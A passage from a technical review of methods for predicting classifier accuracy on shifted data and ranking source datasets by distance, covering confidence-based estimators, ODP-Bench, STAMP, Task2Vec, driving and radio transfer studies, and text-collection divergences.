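| Fréchet distance | 3.9 | 11.3 | 71.3 |
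| MMD | 4.9 | 10.4 | 73.8 |
| Average confidence (no line) | 7.6 | 9.2 | 47.6 |
| Difference of confidences (no line) | 4.3 | 7.2 | 47.4 |
| Difference of confidences | 3.9 | 5.0 | 38.9 |

On corruptions that the line had not been fitted to, all three distances worked well, and the Fréchet distance tied for best. On natural shifts, none of them beat average confidence, which needs no fitting. The proxy A-distance, based on how easily a classifier separates two datasets, did worse than assuming that accuracy stays the same. The MMD here is the gap between the two datasets' average feature vectors.

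ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that its collectors chose because an ImageNet classifier got them wrong. Accuracy fell by about 87 points, and no method came close to predicting this drop. Predictions from the proxy A-distance could be wrong by more than 100 points because a fitted line can give accuracies below 0% or above 100%.

If someone labels *n* randomly chosen target images, the accuracy measured on them has an average error of at most about 40/√*n* points. Labelling 64 images therefore gives an average error of at most about 5 points, which matches the best prediction error on natural shifts (5.0 points) and requires no assumption about the shift.

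### Is the distance at fault, or the line?

Guillory and colleagues leave open whether the distances contain information only about synthetic shifts or also about natural shifts, which would then need a different line. Replacing the line with a small neural network gave much the same results, so a curved relationship is not the explanation.

Their supplement suggests that the explanation differs between distances. For the proxy A-distance, the line seems to be wrong. Across all networks and natural shifts, only the confidence-based measures correlated more strongly with the actual drops, yet the proxy A-distance gave the worst predictions. A measure that correlates well with the drops can predict them badly only if the line is wrong.

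For the Fréchet distance, however, the line that Guillory and colleagues fitted to natural shifts worked almost as well on corruptions as lines fitted to other corruptions. Its errors on the two groups of corruptions were 4.5 and 5.6 points, compared with 3.9 and 4.4. The two kinds of shift therefore seem to have similar lines, and accuracy on natural test sets is probably harder to predict because they lie farther from any line, as Caltech does. Neither conclusion is firm, because there are only six natural test sets and three are versions of the same one.

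Fitting to natural shifts also reduced the error of the difference of confidences on ImageNet-A, from 38.9 to 29.3 points. The error of the proxy A-distance fell from 110.9 to 73.4 points, while those of the Fréchet distance and MMD hardly changed. All three distances still had errors of at least 69 points.

### Why confidence works, and when it misleads

Both studies compute distances from the features that feed into the network's last layer. The network computes its confidence from the same features, so any information its confidence carries about the images is also in the features. But confidence also depends on the last layer's weights, which determine which changes in the features affect the predictions.

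Suppose a classifier has two features and uses only the first. If the second feature rises by 10 for every image in a test set, the Fréchet distance is 100, but the predictions and their confidence stay the same. If the first feature instead moves by 1 towards the boundary between the classes, the Fréchet distance is only 1, but confidence falls and many predictions may be wrong.

A network that relies on a clue that is usually right remains confident when the clue fails, so its confidence is then a misleading guide to its accuracy. In CelebA, a collection of photographs of faces, most of the blond people are women. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that networks trained to recognise blond hair tend to classify blond men as not blond, with high confidence.

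Training can also disturb the relationship between confidence and accuracy. Guillory and colleagues found that the difference of confidences helped much less for networks whose training included synthetic corruptions, and for one of them it did no better than average confidence. It also did worse than average confidence on two of the eight held-out corruptions, both kinds of blur.

### Thresholds and disagreement

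Another way to use confidence is to count the images on which it exceeds a threshold. With a fixed threshold of 0.7, Deng and Zheng got a typical error of 1.5 points on the three collections of photographs, lower than their neural network's, but 18.1 points on digits. Raising the threshold to 0.9 increased the error on photographs to 7.0 points. Without target labels, they had no way to choose the right threshold.

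Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use labelled source data to choose the confidence threshold. If a classifier is 80% accurate on 1,000 source images, they set the threshold so that 800 of those images lie above it. The predicted accuracy on the target is the share of target images above the same threshold. This method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), tends to overestimate accuracy, as noted earlier. Some images above the threshold are misclassified, and some below it are classified correctly. The threshold makes these two groups equal in size on the source, and the estimate is correct if they are also equal in size on the target.

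Another approach is to train a second network on the same data from a different random start, and to estimate the error as the share of target images on which the two networks disagree. The table compares the methods without any fitted lines. Its last column uses the 40/√*n* rule to show roughly how many randomly chosen target images one would have to label to match ATC's error.

| Shift | Difference of confidences | Disagreement | ATC | Labels to match ATC |
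|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 | 2,500 |
| Animals, familiar kinds | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 | 90 |
| Animals, new kinds | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 | 12 |
| Objects, new kinds | 29.3 | 29.6 | 18.3 | 5 |

In the last two rows, the target contains kinds of animal or object that were not in the training data but belong to the same broad classes. For example, a classifier might learn "dog" from some breeds and be tested on others. ATC estimates accuracy about as well as thousands of labeled target examples would on natural ImageNet shifts, but only about as well as five would on new kinds of object.

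Fitted lines also predict accuracy poorly on new kinds. For the animals, Garg and colleagues used familiar kinds to fit a line that predicts accuracy from the difference of confidences. This reduced the error on new kinds from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC's error was 10.2 points without a fitted line.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) predicts target accuracy from how often pairs of networks agree. On many datasets, plotting the target accuracies of different networks against their source accuracies gives points close to a line. The agreement rates between pairs of networks follow almost the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a developer can fit the agreement line and use it to predict a network's target accuracy from its source accuracy. In a simplified example, pairs that agree on 90% of source images agree on 70% of target images, and pairs that agree on 80% of source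 images agree on 50% of target images. A network with 85% source accuracy should then have about 60% target accuracy.

A developer can check whether the agreement rates form a line before relying on the method, which is a partial safeguard. *Agreement-on-the-Line* reports the pattern across a wide range of neural networks and test sets but does not claim that it always holds.

### No estimator works for every shift

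The earlier example of cats and dogs with swapped labels shows that unlabelled images can't reveal every drop in accuracy. Garg and colleagues proved a more general result. Even a developer who knows the labelled source distribution and the distribution of target inputs exactly can determine the target accuracy of every possible classifier only if they can also determine how likely each label is for each target input.

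Suppose two labelling rules both fit everything the developer knows. Take a classifier that predicts 0 wherever the first rule makes label 1 more likely than the second does, and predicts 1 wherever the first rule makes it less likely. This classifier has a higher error under the first rule than under the second, but the available data are the same in both cases, so they cannot determine its accuracy. Predicting accuracy is therefore, in general, as hard as finding the best classifier for the target.

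The result holds even if the shift is known to be one of the two standard kinds. In this invented example, half of a clinic's patients in January have flu. Among patients with flu, 90% cough, compared with 30% of the others. A classifier that diagnoses flu in everyone who coughs is 80% accurate. In July, only 36% of patients cough, and nobody has confirmed the diagnoses.

- Under covariate shift, a cough means what it meant in January, when 75% of the patients who coughed had flu and 87.5% of the others did not. The accuracy in July is 0.36 × 75% + 0.64 × 87.5% = 83%.
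- Under label shift, flu patients cough as often as before, so the share with flu must have fallen to 10% to produce so few coughs. The accuracy is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 70% = 72%.

The data are the same in both cases, but accuracy has risen in one and fallen in the other, so an estimator that is correct for one kind of shift must be wrong for the other. In symmetrical cases, though, the two accuracies can be equal. For example, if 80% of flu patients and 20% of the others cough, accuracy is 80% under either shift. Garg and colleagues state that the two accuracies differ for every classifier, but this relies on a sign error in their proof. The general result doesn't depend on this step.

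Every estimator relies on an assumption about the shift. Fitting a line to accuracy against distance works only if the new test set lies near the same line as the old ones. Garg and colleagues prove that ATC is exact in an artificial task where only the reliability of a misleading clue changes. If the range of the useful clue also changes, ATC's estimate can be biased.

### Ranking models instead of test sets

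*ODP-Bench*, by Yu and colleagues, compares ten methods on 29 shifted test sets, 27 of images and two of text, using 1,444 trained models. Guillory and colleagues predicted the accuracy of a fixed network on different test sets, whereas Yu and colleagues rank different models on the same test set by predicted performance and report the Spearman correlation with the true ranking.

A distance computed on one fixed set of features can't predict how accuracy differs between models, because it gives the same number for every model. Computing it on each model's own features gives different numbers, but they may not be comparable. Guillory and colleagues found that the Fréchet distance and MMD were almost useless for predicting accuracy when they pooled all their networks, though the correlations were much stronger within a single network. *ODP-Bench* does not test the Fréchet distance, MMD or the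 proxy A-distance.

It does include two methods based on optimal transport. Confidence Optimal Transport (COT) computes the Wasserstein distance between the class probabilities a model predicts for the target images and the true labels of source images. COTT is a version that applies a threshold to the transport costs. Both measure a distance between sets of labels instead of sets of images. The table averages the published correlations for these two and three other methods.

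| Method | All 29 test sets | Three subpopulation sets | Other 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| Agreement-on-the-line | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.74 |
| COTT | 0.59 | −0.85 | 0.76 |
| COT | 0.36 | −0.89 | 0.50 |
| Difference of confidences | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

COTT has the highest average on the 26 ordinary test sets, slightly ahead of agreement and ATC. It ranks the models almost backwards on the other three, which each contain only the group on which models do worst: waterbirds photographed on land, blond men, and women with an illness visible on their chest X-rays.

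The reversal occurs because all the images in such a group have the same label, whereas the source has a mixture. Suppose three quarters of the source birds are landbirds and every target bird is a waterbird. A perfect model labels all the target birds as waterbirds, so its predictions are far from the source labels, and COT gives it a poor score. A model that labels three quarters of them as landbirds matches the source proportions and gets a good score, although it is 25% accurate. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that both methods assume the label proportions change little.

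The low score for the difference of confidences looks surprising after its success in 2021. Part of the reason may be that Yu and colleagues describe the measure as the difference alone, which reflects how much a model's accuracy drops. The ranking is by final accuracy, which also depends on how accurate the model was to begin with.

As in the earlier studies, accuracy was easy to predict on corrupted images. Nine of the ten methods had correlations above 0.7 on the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. No method reached that level on CelebA or on two collections of wildlife photographs from new camera locations. But some natural shifts are easy too, as nine methods also exceeded 0.7 on NICO++, where the backgrounds change, for example from grass to water. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because the inputs in NICO++ change more than the relation between inputs and labels does.

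They also tested whether accuracy on small groups is inherently hard to predict. They ranked models separately on each of the seven classes in PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The average correlation for five methods was between 0.64 and 0.79, so a test set with only one class does not by itself make these methods fail. Misleading clues, such as the link between hair colour and sex, seem to be the main cause of the failures.

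### Ranking models without target data

Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, published in September 2026, rank models without using any target images. They run each model on pairs of source images that should give similar outputs, such as successive X-rays of one patient, and on random pairs. The score is

STAMP = 1 − (average squared difference in outputs for matched pairs) / (average squared difference for random pairs)

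For the ResNet-18 network, the averages were 0.0050 and 0.0224, which gives a score of about 0.78. A high score means the model's outputs depend more on the patient than on details such as posture or scanner settings.

They scored 44 chest X-ray models on images from the US National Institutes of Health and compared the ranking with the models' performance on four other collections. The table gives the Spearman correlations. For the second column, they ranked the models by area under the curve (AUC) on labelled source images.

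| Target | STAMP | Source AUC | ATC | Agreement-on-the-line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| RSNA | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

STAMP clearly beats the two methods that use target images, but source AUC does slightly better on average (0.727 against 0.715). A developer with labelled source data can pick the model that does best on it. *ODP-Bench* does not include this baseline among its ten methods, so its correlations don't show how much those methods add to it.

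STAMP contains some information that source AUC lacks. Among models with similar source AUC, it had a partial correlation of 0.545 with performance on VinDr-CXR. The score covers 14 conditions, but RSNA tests only for pneumonia. Computing the score from the pneumonia output alone raised the correlation on RSNA from 0.31 to 0.66.

On photographs, the correlations were even higher. For 27 ImageNet models, they ranged from 0.905 on corrupted images to 0.984 on ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles. Here each matched pair consisted of two images from the same class, so the score needed source labels. On Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from different countries and income levels, the correlation was 0.940 for STAMP and 0.902 for ImageNet accuracy.

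STAMP gives a model the same score whatever the target dataset, so a hospital cannot use it to detect that its own images are unusually difficult. It also ranks classifiers without estimating their accuracy, so the hospital could use it to choose between classifiers but not to decide whether the best one is good enough. Mahbub and Biswas mention FID and MMD only in a table of theoretical properties and did not run them. The 2021 experiments by Guillory and colleagues therefore remain the most direct test of how well these distances predict accuracy on shifted images, but the newest networks they tested are now more than five years old.

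## Predicting transfer from tables of trained models

The experiments on shifted image test sets mostly kept the training data fixed and changed the test data or the model. A team choosing a source dataset needs a distance that can compare training datasets. Testing such a distance requires a table of model errors for every pair of source and target datasets.

### Twenty areas of one campus

Morais and colleagues built such a table from simulated radio signals on the campus of Arizona State University. The simulation traces radio waves from one base station to receivers a metre apart, including reflections and waves that bend over roofs. The researchers divided the campus into 20 areas, each with roughly 5,000 data points, and treated each one as a dataset.

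Their first task was to compress the report a phone has to send to the base station about how the signal changed on its way. An autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and reconstructs it, cuts this report from 1,024 numbers to 32. Each network's error was below 1% of the signal's energy within its own area and higher elsewhere. The table shows how well each distance correlated with the increase in error. PCA keeps the 32 directions in which the data vary most, and UMAP arranges the points on a plane so that neighbours in the raw data stay neighbours.

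| Distance | Raw data | PCA | UMAP | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between averages | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Wasserstein | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Proxy A-distance | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.14 | −0.08 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | −0.06 | −0.13 | 0.04 | −0.02 |

The choice of features often mattered more than the choice of distance. With UMAP, the gap between averages went from one of the weaker measures to the best. The proxy A-distance depended least on the features, probably because its classifier learns which differences to use. Three distances between subspaces each took over four hours to compute on the raw data, and none had a positive correlation.

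The MMD results look like a mistake. With a linear kernel, MMD² is the square of the gap between averages, so it must rank the pairs of areas in the same order. Yet on the autoencoder's features, the gap's correlation was 0.93 and linear MMD's was 0.04. Squaring could lower the correlation that much only if a few pairs were extremely far apart. The paper discusses MMD alongside measures computed from histograms, so the researchers may have applied it to histograms instead of points. The low figures are therefore weak evidence against MMD.

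The autoencoder column is also less useful than it looks, because the network that supplied its features had been trained on all 20 areas for the same task whose difficulty the distances were meant to predict. Morais and colleagues treat this column as a benchmark for the best achievable result. UMAP needs no such training, but it must be fitted again if a 21st area is added.

All 20 areas lie within a rectangle of 410 by 320 metres, and places near each other tend to receive similar signals. The distance in metres between two areas might therefore predict transfer quite well, but the study doesn't report this baseline. It also doesn't test the dataset distances on measured signals.

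The high correlations imply that transfer on this campus hardly depends on direction. The best symmetric distance had a correlation of 0.94, so it accounts for 88% of the variation in the table, and differences between the two directions can account for at most 12%. Direction would probably matter more for datasets that differ more in size and variety.

### What labels added

Morais and colleagues then used the same areas for two classification tasks. In one, a network predicts whether the phone has a clear line of sight to the base station. In the other, it predicts which of 32 beams would give the phone the strongest signal.

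For these tasks they proposed a label-aware distance. For each label, it measures the distance between the points with that label in one dataset and those in the other, then averages over all labels. If only one dataset has a label, it instead uses a penalty of half the largest distance between any two points with that label in the whole collection.

Unlike OTDD, this distance matches labels by name. If someone swaps the labels of the cat and dog photographs, the distance reflects the swap because it compares cats with dogs. Developers need this sensitivity for zero-shot transfer. If two datasets share no labels, though, the distance consists entirely of penalties.

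| Task and features | Wasserstein | Label-aware Wasserstein | Average distance between points | Label-aware version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line of sight, raw data | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Line of sight, UMAP | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Beam, raw data | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.75 |
| Beam, UMAP | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

With UMAP, using labels raised the correlations by about 0.3 for line of sight but by at most 0.06 for beams. The gap between averages, which ignores labels, also reached a correlation of 0.79 for beams. The best beam depends largely on where the phone is, so the inputs probably already contain most of the information that labels would add. On raw data, using labels helped in only one of the four comparisons.

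The line-of-sight results include only areas where both labels occur, because a model can't learn a label that is missing from its training data. The penalty therefore never applied, and the gain came entirely from comparing examples with the same label. Morais and colleagues acknowledge that the penalties depend too much on the particular problem.

### 552 pairs of driving datasets

The 24 datasets in the driving study by Westny and colleagues vary much more, from German motorways to pedestrians in Cyprus. On each one they trained a reduced version of QCNet, a forecasting network that predicts six possible paths for every road user. The error is the average distance between the true path over three seconds and the closest of the six. They chose QCNet partly because its design differs from that of the network that produced the scene vectors.

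The KL divergence between datasets was a much better predictor than three other measures computed on the same kind of scene vectors. The last column shows forgetting, which is explained below.

| Measure | Correlation with zero-shot error | Correlation with forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.811 | 0.729 |
| Wasserstein | 0.482 | 0.296 |
| L1 distance | 0.468 | 0.254 |
| MMD | 0.412 | 0.245 |

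Westny and colleagues see this as support for describing each dataset by a Gaussian. But the KL divergence is also the only one of the four that depends on direction, which could explain much of its lead. Recomputing the correlation with the divergence averaged over the two directions would show how much, but they don't report this.

They also chose the settings for the KL divergence by their correlation with the same 552 errors. This probably inflates the result only slightly, since the correlation was still 0.736 with the worst-performing scene vector size. The settings affected the divergences far more than the correlation. One change reduced the median divergence by a factor of 875 but lowered the correlation only from 0.817 to 0.811. The divergences are therefore informative only as a ranking.

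The embedding network won't have been trained on a new dataset. To simulate this, Westny and colleagues retrained the network without three of the datasets. It still placed each of the three near a dataset it plausibly resembles, such as Waymo near Argoverse, another American driving collection. The divergence was now 134 with nuScenes as target and Waymo as source, and 968 with the roles swapped. The same direction still had the smaller divergence, but the ratio between the two fell from about 100 to 7. They don't report how well the retrained network's divergences predict errors.

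The divergence outperformed simple rules for choosing a source by more than the correlations suggest. The last column below shows the average increase in error over using the best available source.

| Rule for choosing a source | Choice among the best three | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest KL divergence | 83.3% | 21% |
| Most similar average speed | 37.5% | 70% |
| Largest dataset | 20.8% | 243% |
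| Random | 13.2% | 667% |

The figure for random choice probably reflects a few pairs that transfer very badly, such as a model trained on pedestrians and tested on a motorway. Nobody on the junction team would choose such a pair, so matching the average speed is a fairer baseline.

There is much less evidence on fine-tuning. Westny and colleagues fine-tuned models from several sources on one target, Argoverse, and found that closer sources generally gave lower errors. They report no correlation, and results from a single target can't show whether the pattern is general.

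They also measured forgetting, the rise in a model's error on its original source after fine-tuning on another dataset. This matters only if the model must still work on that source, as when a company wants one model for several cities. Across 20 pairs drawn from five datasets, forgetting increased with the distance between the two datasets. The correlation was 0.729, with a 95% interval from 0.403 to 0.913, but the pairs are not independent because each dataset appears in eight of them. Longer scene vectors predicted forgetting better but zero-shot error worse, so the best description of a dataset may depend on what one wants to predict.

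### Nine points in two clusters

Ning and Braza (2026), in *TLDChoiceNet*, tried to directly predict accuracy after fine-tuning. They trained a small image network on different sources, fine-tuned it on 1,000 photographs of plant leaves, and recorded the accuracy. They then trained a second network to predict that accuracy from descriptions of the source and target.

The second version of this predictor has 1.1 million adjustable parameters and was trained on 94 examples. Its mean squared error on new sources was 0.031, or a typical error of about 18 percentage points. Ning and Braza say that the accuracies ranged over only about 15 points. Guessing the middle of that range every time would be wrong by at most 8 points. The first version had a typical error of 39 points, which rose to 68 when they also changed the fine-tuning dataset. They don't report the second version's error with a changed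 fine-tuning dataset.

They also propose two measures that need no training. The first compares the mean, skew and kurtosis of the pixel values, and a line fitted to it explains 89% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.894). The second is the average correlation between the classes' features in a pre-trained network, and it explains 97%. Both figures come from the same nine sources. Three are sets of images of diseased plants, with accuracies from 84.5 to 89%, and six are sets of images of birds, with accuracies from 15.5 to 25.4%.

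Predicting each source's accuracy from the average for its group, plants or birds, would explain 99% of the variation in accuracy. Among the six bird sources, the second measure has a correlation of −0.06 with accuracy, so it can't rank them. The first does better, at −0.79 (smaller distances went with higher accuracy), but six points are too few to rely on. The study used one small network and one target, and it shows that plants were a better source than birds for recognising leaves, but little about dataset distances. The paper also doesn't explain how accuracies between 15.5% and 89% fit with its statement that they ranged over about 15 points.

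### Describing a dataset by what a network needs

Distances between features reflect differences that a model may ignore. For example, the proxy A-distance was larger when every source photograph had a harmless watermark than when only the cat photographs had a misleading one. One remedy is to measure distance using a model that has learned the task.

Achille, Maji and colleagues (2019), in *Task2Vec*, describe a labelled dataset by how much each part of a fixed network matters for predicting its labels. The method has four steps:

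1. Take a "probe" network already trained on ImageNet and retrain only its last layer on the dataset.
2. For each of the other weights, estimate how much the network's predictions would change if the weight changed slightly. This sensitivity is the weight's Fisher information.
3. Average the sensitivities within each filter, a group of weights that together detect one visual pattern.
4. Use the resulting list, with one number per filter, as the description of the dataset.

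If the weights change by a small amount δ, the average KL divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately δᵀ*F*δ, where *F* is the Fisher information matrix. Task2Vec keeps only the diagonal of *F*, so it ignores interactions between weights.

Images near the boundary between classes contribute most. In a simple two-class network, an image's contribution is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted probability of the first class. This product is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at *p* = 0.99. A filter that responds to something unrelated to the labels contributes almost nothing. So the harmless watermark should barely change the description, while the misleading one should change it a lot.

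Task2Vec can also separate tasks that use the same images. In a collection of clothing photographs, one task might be to recognise denim and another to recognise a colour. Average features put all these tasks in one cluster, whereas Task2Vec put recognising jeans close to recognising denim and ripped clothes. Like OTDD, though, Task2Vec isn't affected by swapping label names.

To compare two descriptions, Achille and colleagues first divide each by the sum of the two, filter by filter, and then measure the angle between the results. This distance is symmetric. They also define a directed version:

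*d*(source → target) = *d*_sym(source, target) − α *d*_sym(source, trivial task)

The trivial task has nothing to learn, so the second term favors complex sources. Suppose source A is at distance 0.30 from the target and 0.20 from the trivial task, while source B is at 0.35 and 0.80. With the paper's value of α = 0.15, A scores 0.27 and B scores 0.23. The lower score is better, so B is preferred even though it is further from the target.

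The main experiment used expert networks, each specialised in a different task, such as telling apart the species in one order of animals. For each of 50 new tasks, Achille and colleagues chose one expert, trained a classifier on its features, and compared the error with that of the best expert. The figures are the average relative increase in error.

| Way of choosing | Animals and plants | Mixed tasks |
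|---|---|---|
| Random | 60% | 112% |
| Always the general ImageNet network | 30% | 76% |
| Task2Vec, symmetric | 43% | 40% |
| Task2Vec, directed | 10% | 29% |
| Model2Vec | 7% | 28% |

On animal and plant tasks, picking the expert from the most similar task was worse than always using the ImageNet network. Achille and colleagues explain that experts trained on very similar tasks may be too simple to transfer well. Rewarding complexity when choosing the expert corrected this. Model2Vec does slightly better because it adjusts each expert's position using the results of trained classifiers, so it needs part of the table of trained models that the distance was meant to replace.

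The excess error also depends on the probe. On animals and plants, it was about 10% with a ResNet or DenseNet probe but 38% with a VGG probe, an older design. Always using the ImageNet network gave better results than choosing with the VGG probe.

Later work extended the method to text. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) used such descriptions to rank datasets for training BERT before a final task. On average, both the original Fisher information and an approximation that takes less compute ranked the best dataset higher than ranking by dataset size did. The approximation did better than the original.

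### Testing each dataset's rule on the other

The Cross-Learning Score measures disagreement between datasets more directly. It is the average error of two classifiers, one trained on the source and tested on the target, the other trained on the target and tested on the source.

For simple data, the score depends only on an angle. If the inputs are spread evenly in all directions around a centre, and a straight boundary through that centre separates the labels in each dataset, then the datasets' labels differ only in the two wedges between the boundaries. When the boundaries are at an angle θ, each wedge takes up θ out of a full turn of 2π, so the score is 2θ/2π = θ/π. An angle of 18 degrees gives a score of 0.1. Opposite labels correspond to 180 degrees and a score of 1.

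The score's developers tested it on artificial data with noisy labels. They drew 200 points per dataset from the same input distribution and varied only the angle between the labelling rules. They estimated the score with four types of classifier, giving more weight to the better ones.

| Angle between rules | True score | Estimated score | Wasserstein | OTDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.23 | 0.25 | 2.39 | 6.61 |
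| 60° | 0.38 | 0.39 | 2.39 | 6.76 |
| 90° | 0.50 | 0.49 | 2.39 | 6.80 |
| 120° | 0.62 | 0.62 | 2.39 | 6.75 |
| 180° | 0.77 | 0.75 | 2.39 | 6.61 |

The Wasserstein distance doesn't depend on the angle because the inputs stay the same. OTDD gives the same value for identical and opposite rules because it doesn't use label names. It is 6.61 even for identical rules, mostly because samples of 200 points in ten dimensions lie some way apart. The test suits the new score well because it contains only concept shift.

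The score depends on having classifiers that can learn the rule. When the developers used curved boundaries that none of their four classifier types fitted well, the estimates were 0.17 too high on average, but they still fell steadily as the rules became more alike.

To turn the score into advice, the developers place each source in a positive, ambiguous or negative zone by comparing its score with the error of a model trained and tested on the target alone, allowing for the uncertainty in that error. In the artificial experiments, nearly all of the four transfer methods beat the target-only model in the positive zone. Pooling the data brought no benefit in the negative zone.

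The tests on real data are less convincing. One involved predicting which intensive-care patients would survive, using a target hospital with data on 43 survivors and 43 patients who died. The score put all 11 source hospitals in the positive zone. For each source hospital, the best of the four transfer methods cut the original error of 0.408 by 1% to 16%. But picking the best of four noisy results tends to exaggerate the improvement, and one of the methods, TrAdaBoost, increased the error for seven of the 11 hospitals. Since no hospital fell into another zone, the experiment can't show whether the score separates good sources from bad ones.

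The other test used three sources for the task of telling dogs from wolves. A second collection of dogs and wolves fell into the positive zone and reduced the error by 4.8%. Cats against dogs and horses against camels fell into the negative zone and increased it by 7.9% and 9.1%. All three predictions were right, though most people would also have guessed the order of the three sources. The original error was only 1.65%, so the changes amount to at most 1.5 photographs in a thousand.

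For the last two sources, the score also depends on how their labels are matched to the target's. To test a dog-and-wolf classifier on horses and camels, someone must decide which animal counts as a dog. With two classes, reversing that decision turns a score of 0.3 into 0.7. This makes the score a doubtful guide to fine-tuning, where a source can be just as useful with its labels reversed. The score is a better guide to zero-shot transfer and training on pooled data, where contradictory labels do harm.

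### What the extra information costs

Measures that use labels or a trained model can register differences that feature distances miss, but they also need more from the developer.

| Measure | Target labels | Training needed | Can differ by direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet, MMD or Wasserstein on existing features | no | none | no |
| One-sided Chamfer distance | no | none | yes |
| Proxy A-distance | no | one classifier per pair | no |
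| KL divergence between scene vectors | no | one shared embedding network | yes |
| OTDD | yes | none | no |
| Directed Task2Vec | yes | last layer, once per dataset | yes |
| Cross-Learning Score | yes | at least one model per dataset | only before averaging |

The final step of the Cross-Learning Score averages the errors from both directions of transfer, which hides any difference between them. With the misleading watermark, a model trained on the source gets half the target wrong, while a model trained on the target, which has no watermarks, should do well on the source. The average error is about 25%, which understates the 50% error that a developer would get by training on the source.

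That half of the score is a zero-shot transfer experiment, perhaps with a smaller model. If trained source models already exist and the target has labels, running them on the target is simpler than computing any distance. By the earlier rule of 40/√*n*, 100 labelled images are enough to estimate each model's accuracy with an average error of about 4 points.

The junction team is in a good position to do this because its recordings need no manual labels. The first seconds of each recording are the input, and the next three seconds are the answer. The team can't do three full training runs, but it could train a small forecaster on a sample of each candidate collection and test all three on the junction. A small model might rank the candidates differently from the full one, but a ranking based on dataset distance might also differ.

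Distances are more attractive when there are many candidate models. Achille and colleagues had 156 networks to choose from, so finding the best by trial would mean training 156 classifiers for every new task. Task2Vec needs only one description of the new task, which it can compare with stored descriptions of the old ones. However, someone must first build the library of networks and descriptions, and the whole study took about 1,300 GPU hours.

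## Distances between text collections

The distance between two text collections depends first on how researchers turn documents into points. A document may have three words or a hundred thousand, and researchers can't resize it to a standard grid as they can an image.

### Words, n-grams and embeddings

The simplest way to represent text is to count how often each word occurs. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, and counting two-word runs (bigrams) keeps some of the word order. Embeddings of whole texts are usually similar when the texts have similar meanings.

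Take two invented doctor's notes, "Pneumonia, no effusion" and "Effusion, no pneumonia". (An effusion is a build-up of fluid, here around the lungs.)

| What is counted | Shared by both notes | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Words | three of three | 0 |
| Bigrams | none of two | 1 |
| Words and bigrams | three of five | 0.4 |

The same pair has the smallest possible distance when compared by words and the largest possible when compared by bigrams. An embedding would probably place the notes close together because they concern the same subject, which is useful for sorting notes by topic but not for training a model to detect pneumonia. Embeddings work better than words or bigrams for "Lungs are clear" and "No sign of pneumonia", which mean nearly the same but share no words.

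Some measures combine the two approaches. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) includes the word mover score, the smallest total change needed to turn one text into another, where swapping a word for a near-synonym counts as a small change.

Document length affects each representation differently. Pooling word counts across a collection gives a 10,000-word report as much weight as a hundred 100-word notes, while using one embedding per document gives it the same weight as a single note. The report's embedding may also represent it poorly. Across five text collections and five embedding models, *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) found that the more a text's sentences differ in meaning, the farther the text's embedding lies from the embeddings of its sentences. Splitting documents into passages of similar length reduces both problems.

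In collections of billions of words, even tiny differences in word frequency can be distinguished from sampling error. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compared four web collections used to train language models. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two collections ranged from 0.023 to 0.056, while two halves of the same collection were at most 0.0015 apart. The differences between collections are therefore real, but they may not affect a model trained on these collections.

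### Predicting drops in performance

In *Domain Divergences* (2020), Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues reviewed how language researchers use such measures and tested 12 of them. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on one dataset and measured how much its performance dropped on another. Their 130 transfers covered three tasks: labelling parts of speech, finding names, and judging whether a review is positive. The table shows how strongly some of the measures correlated with the drop.

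| Measure | Parts of speech | Names | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon, word frequencies | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| KL divergence, word frequencies | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Vocabulary overlap (sign reversed) | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Proxy A-distance | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Wasserstein | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| MMD, rational quadratic kernel | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
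| Cosine distance | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

No measure was best on all three tasks. Measures based on simple word frequencies did about as well as those computed on a neural network's features, and clearly better on reviews. For part-of-speech tagging, Kashyap and colleagues cite an earlier finding that unfamiliar words cause many of the errors. Cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors, was almost useless here, although it was widely used in the literature.

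Even the best correlation for parts of speech, 0.48, accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in performance drops. The ranking of the measures is also uncertain. The reviews came from only five product categories, which give 20 ordered pairs. Even if those pairs were independent, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.71 would run from about 0.39 to 0.88.

Kashyap and colleagues also questioned whether a dataset is a sensible unit to compare. They calculated silhouette scores, which are positive when texts lie closer to their own dataset than to any other. Most scores were slightly negative, so the datasets overlapped heavily. They recommend grouping texts by their features instead of assuming each dataset is a separate domain.

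### Three medical specialties

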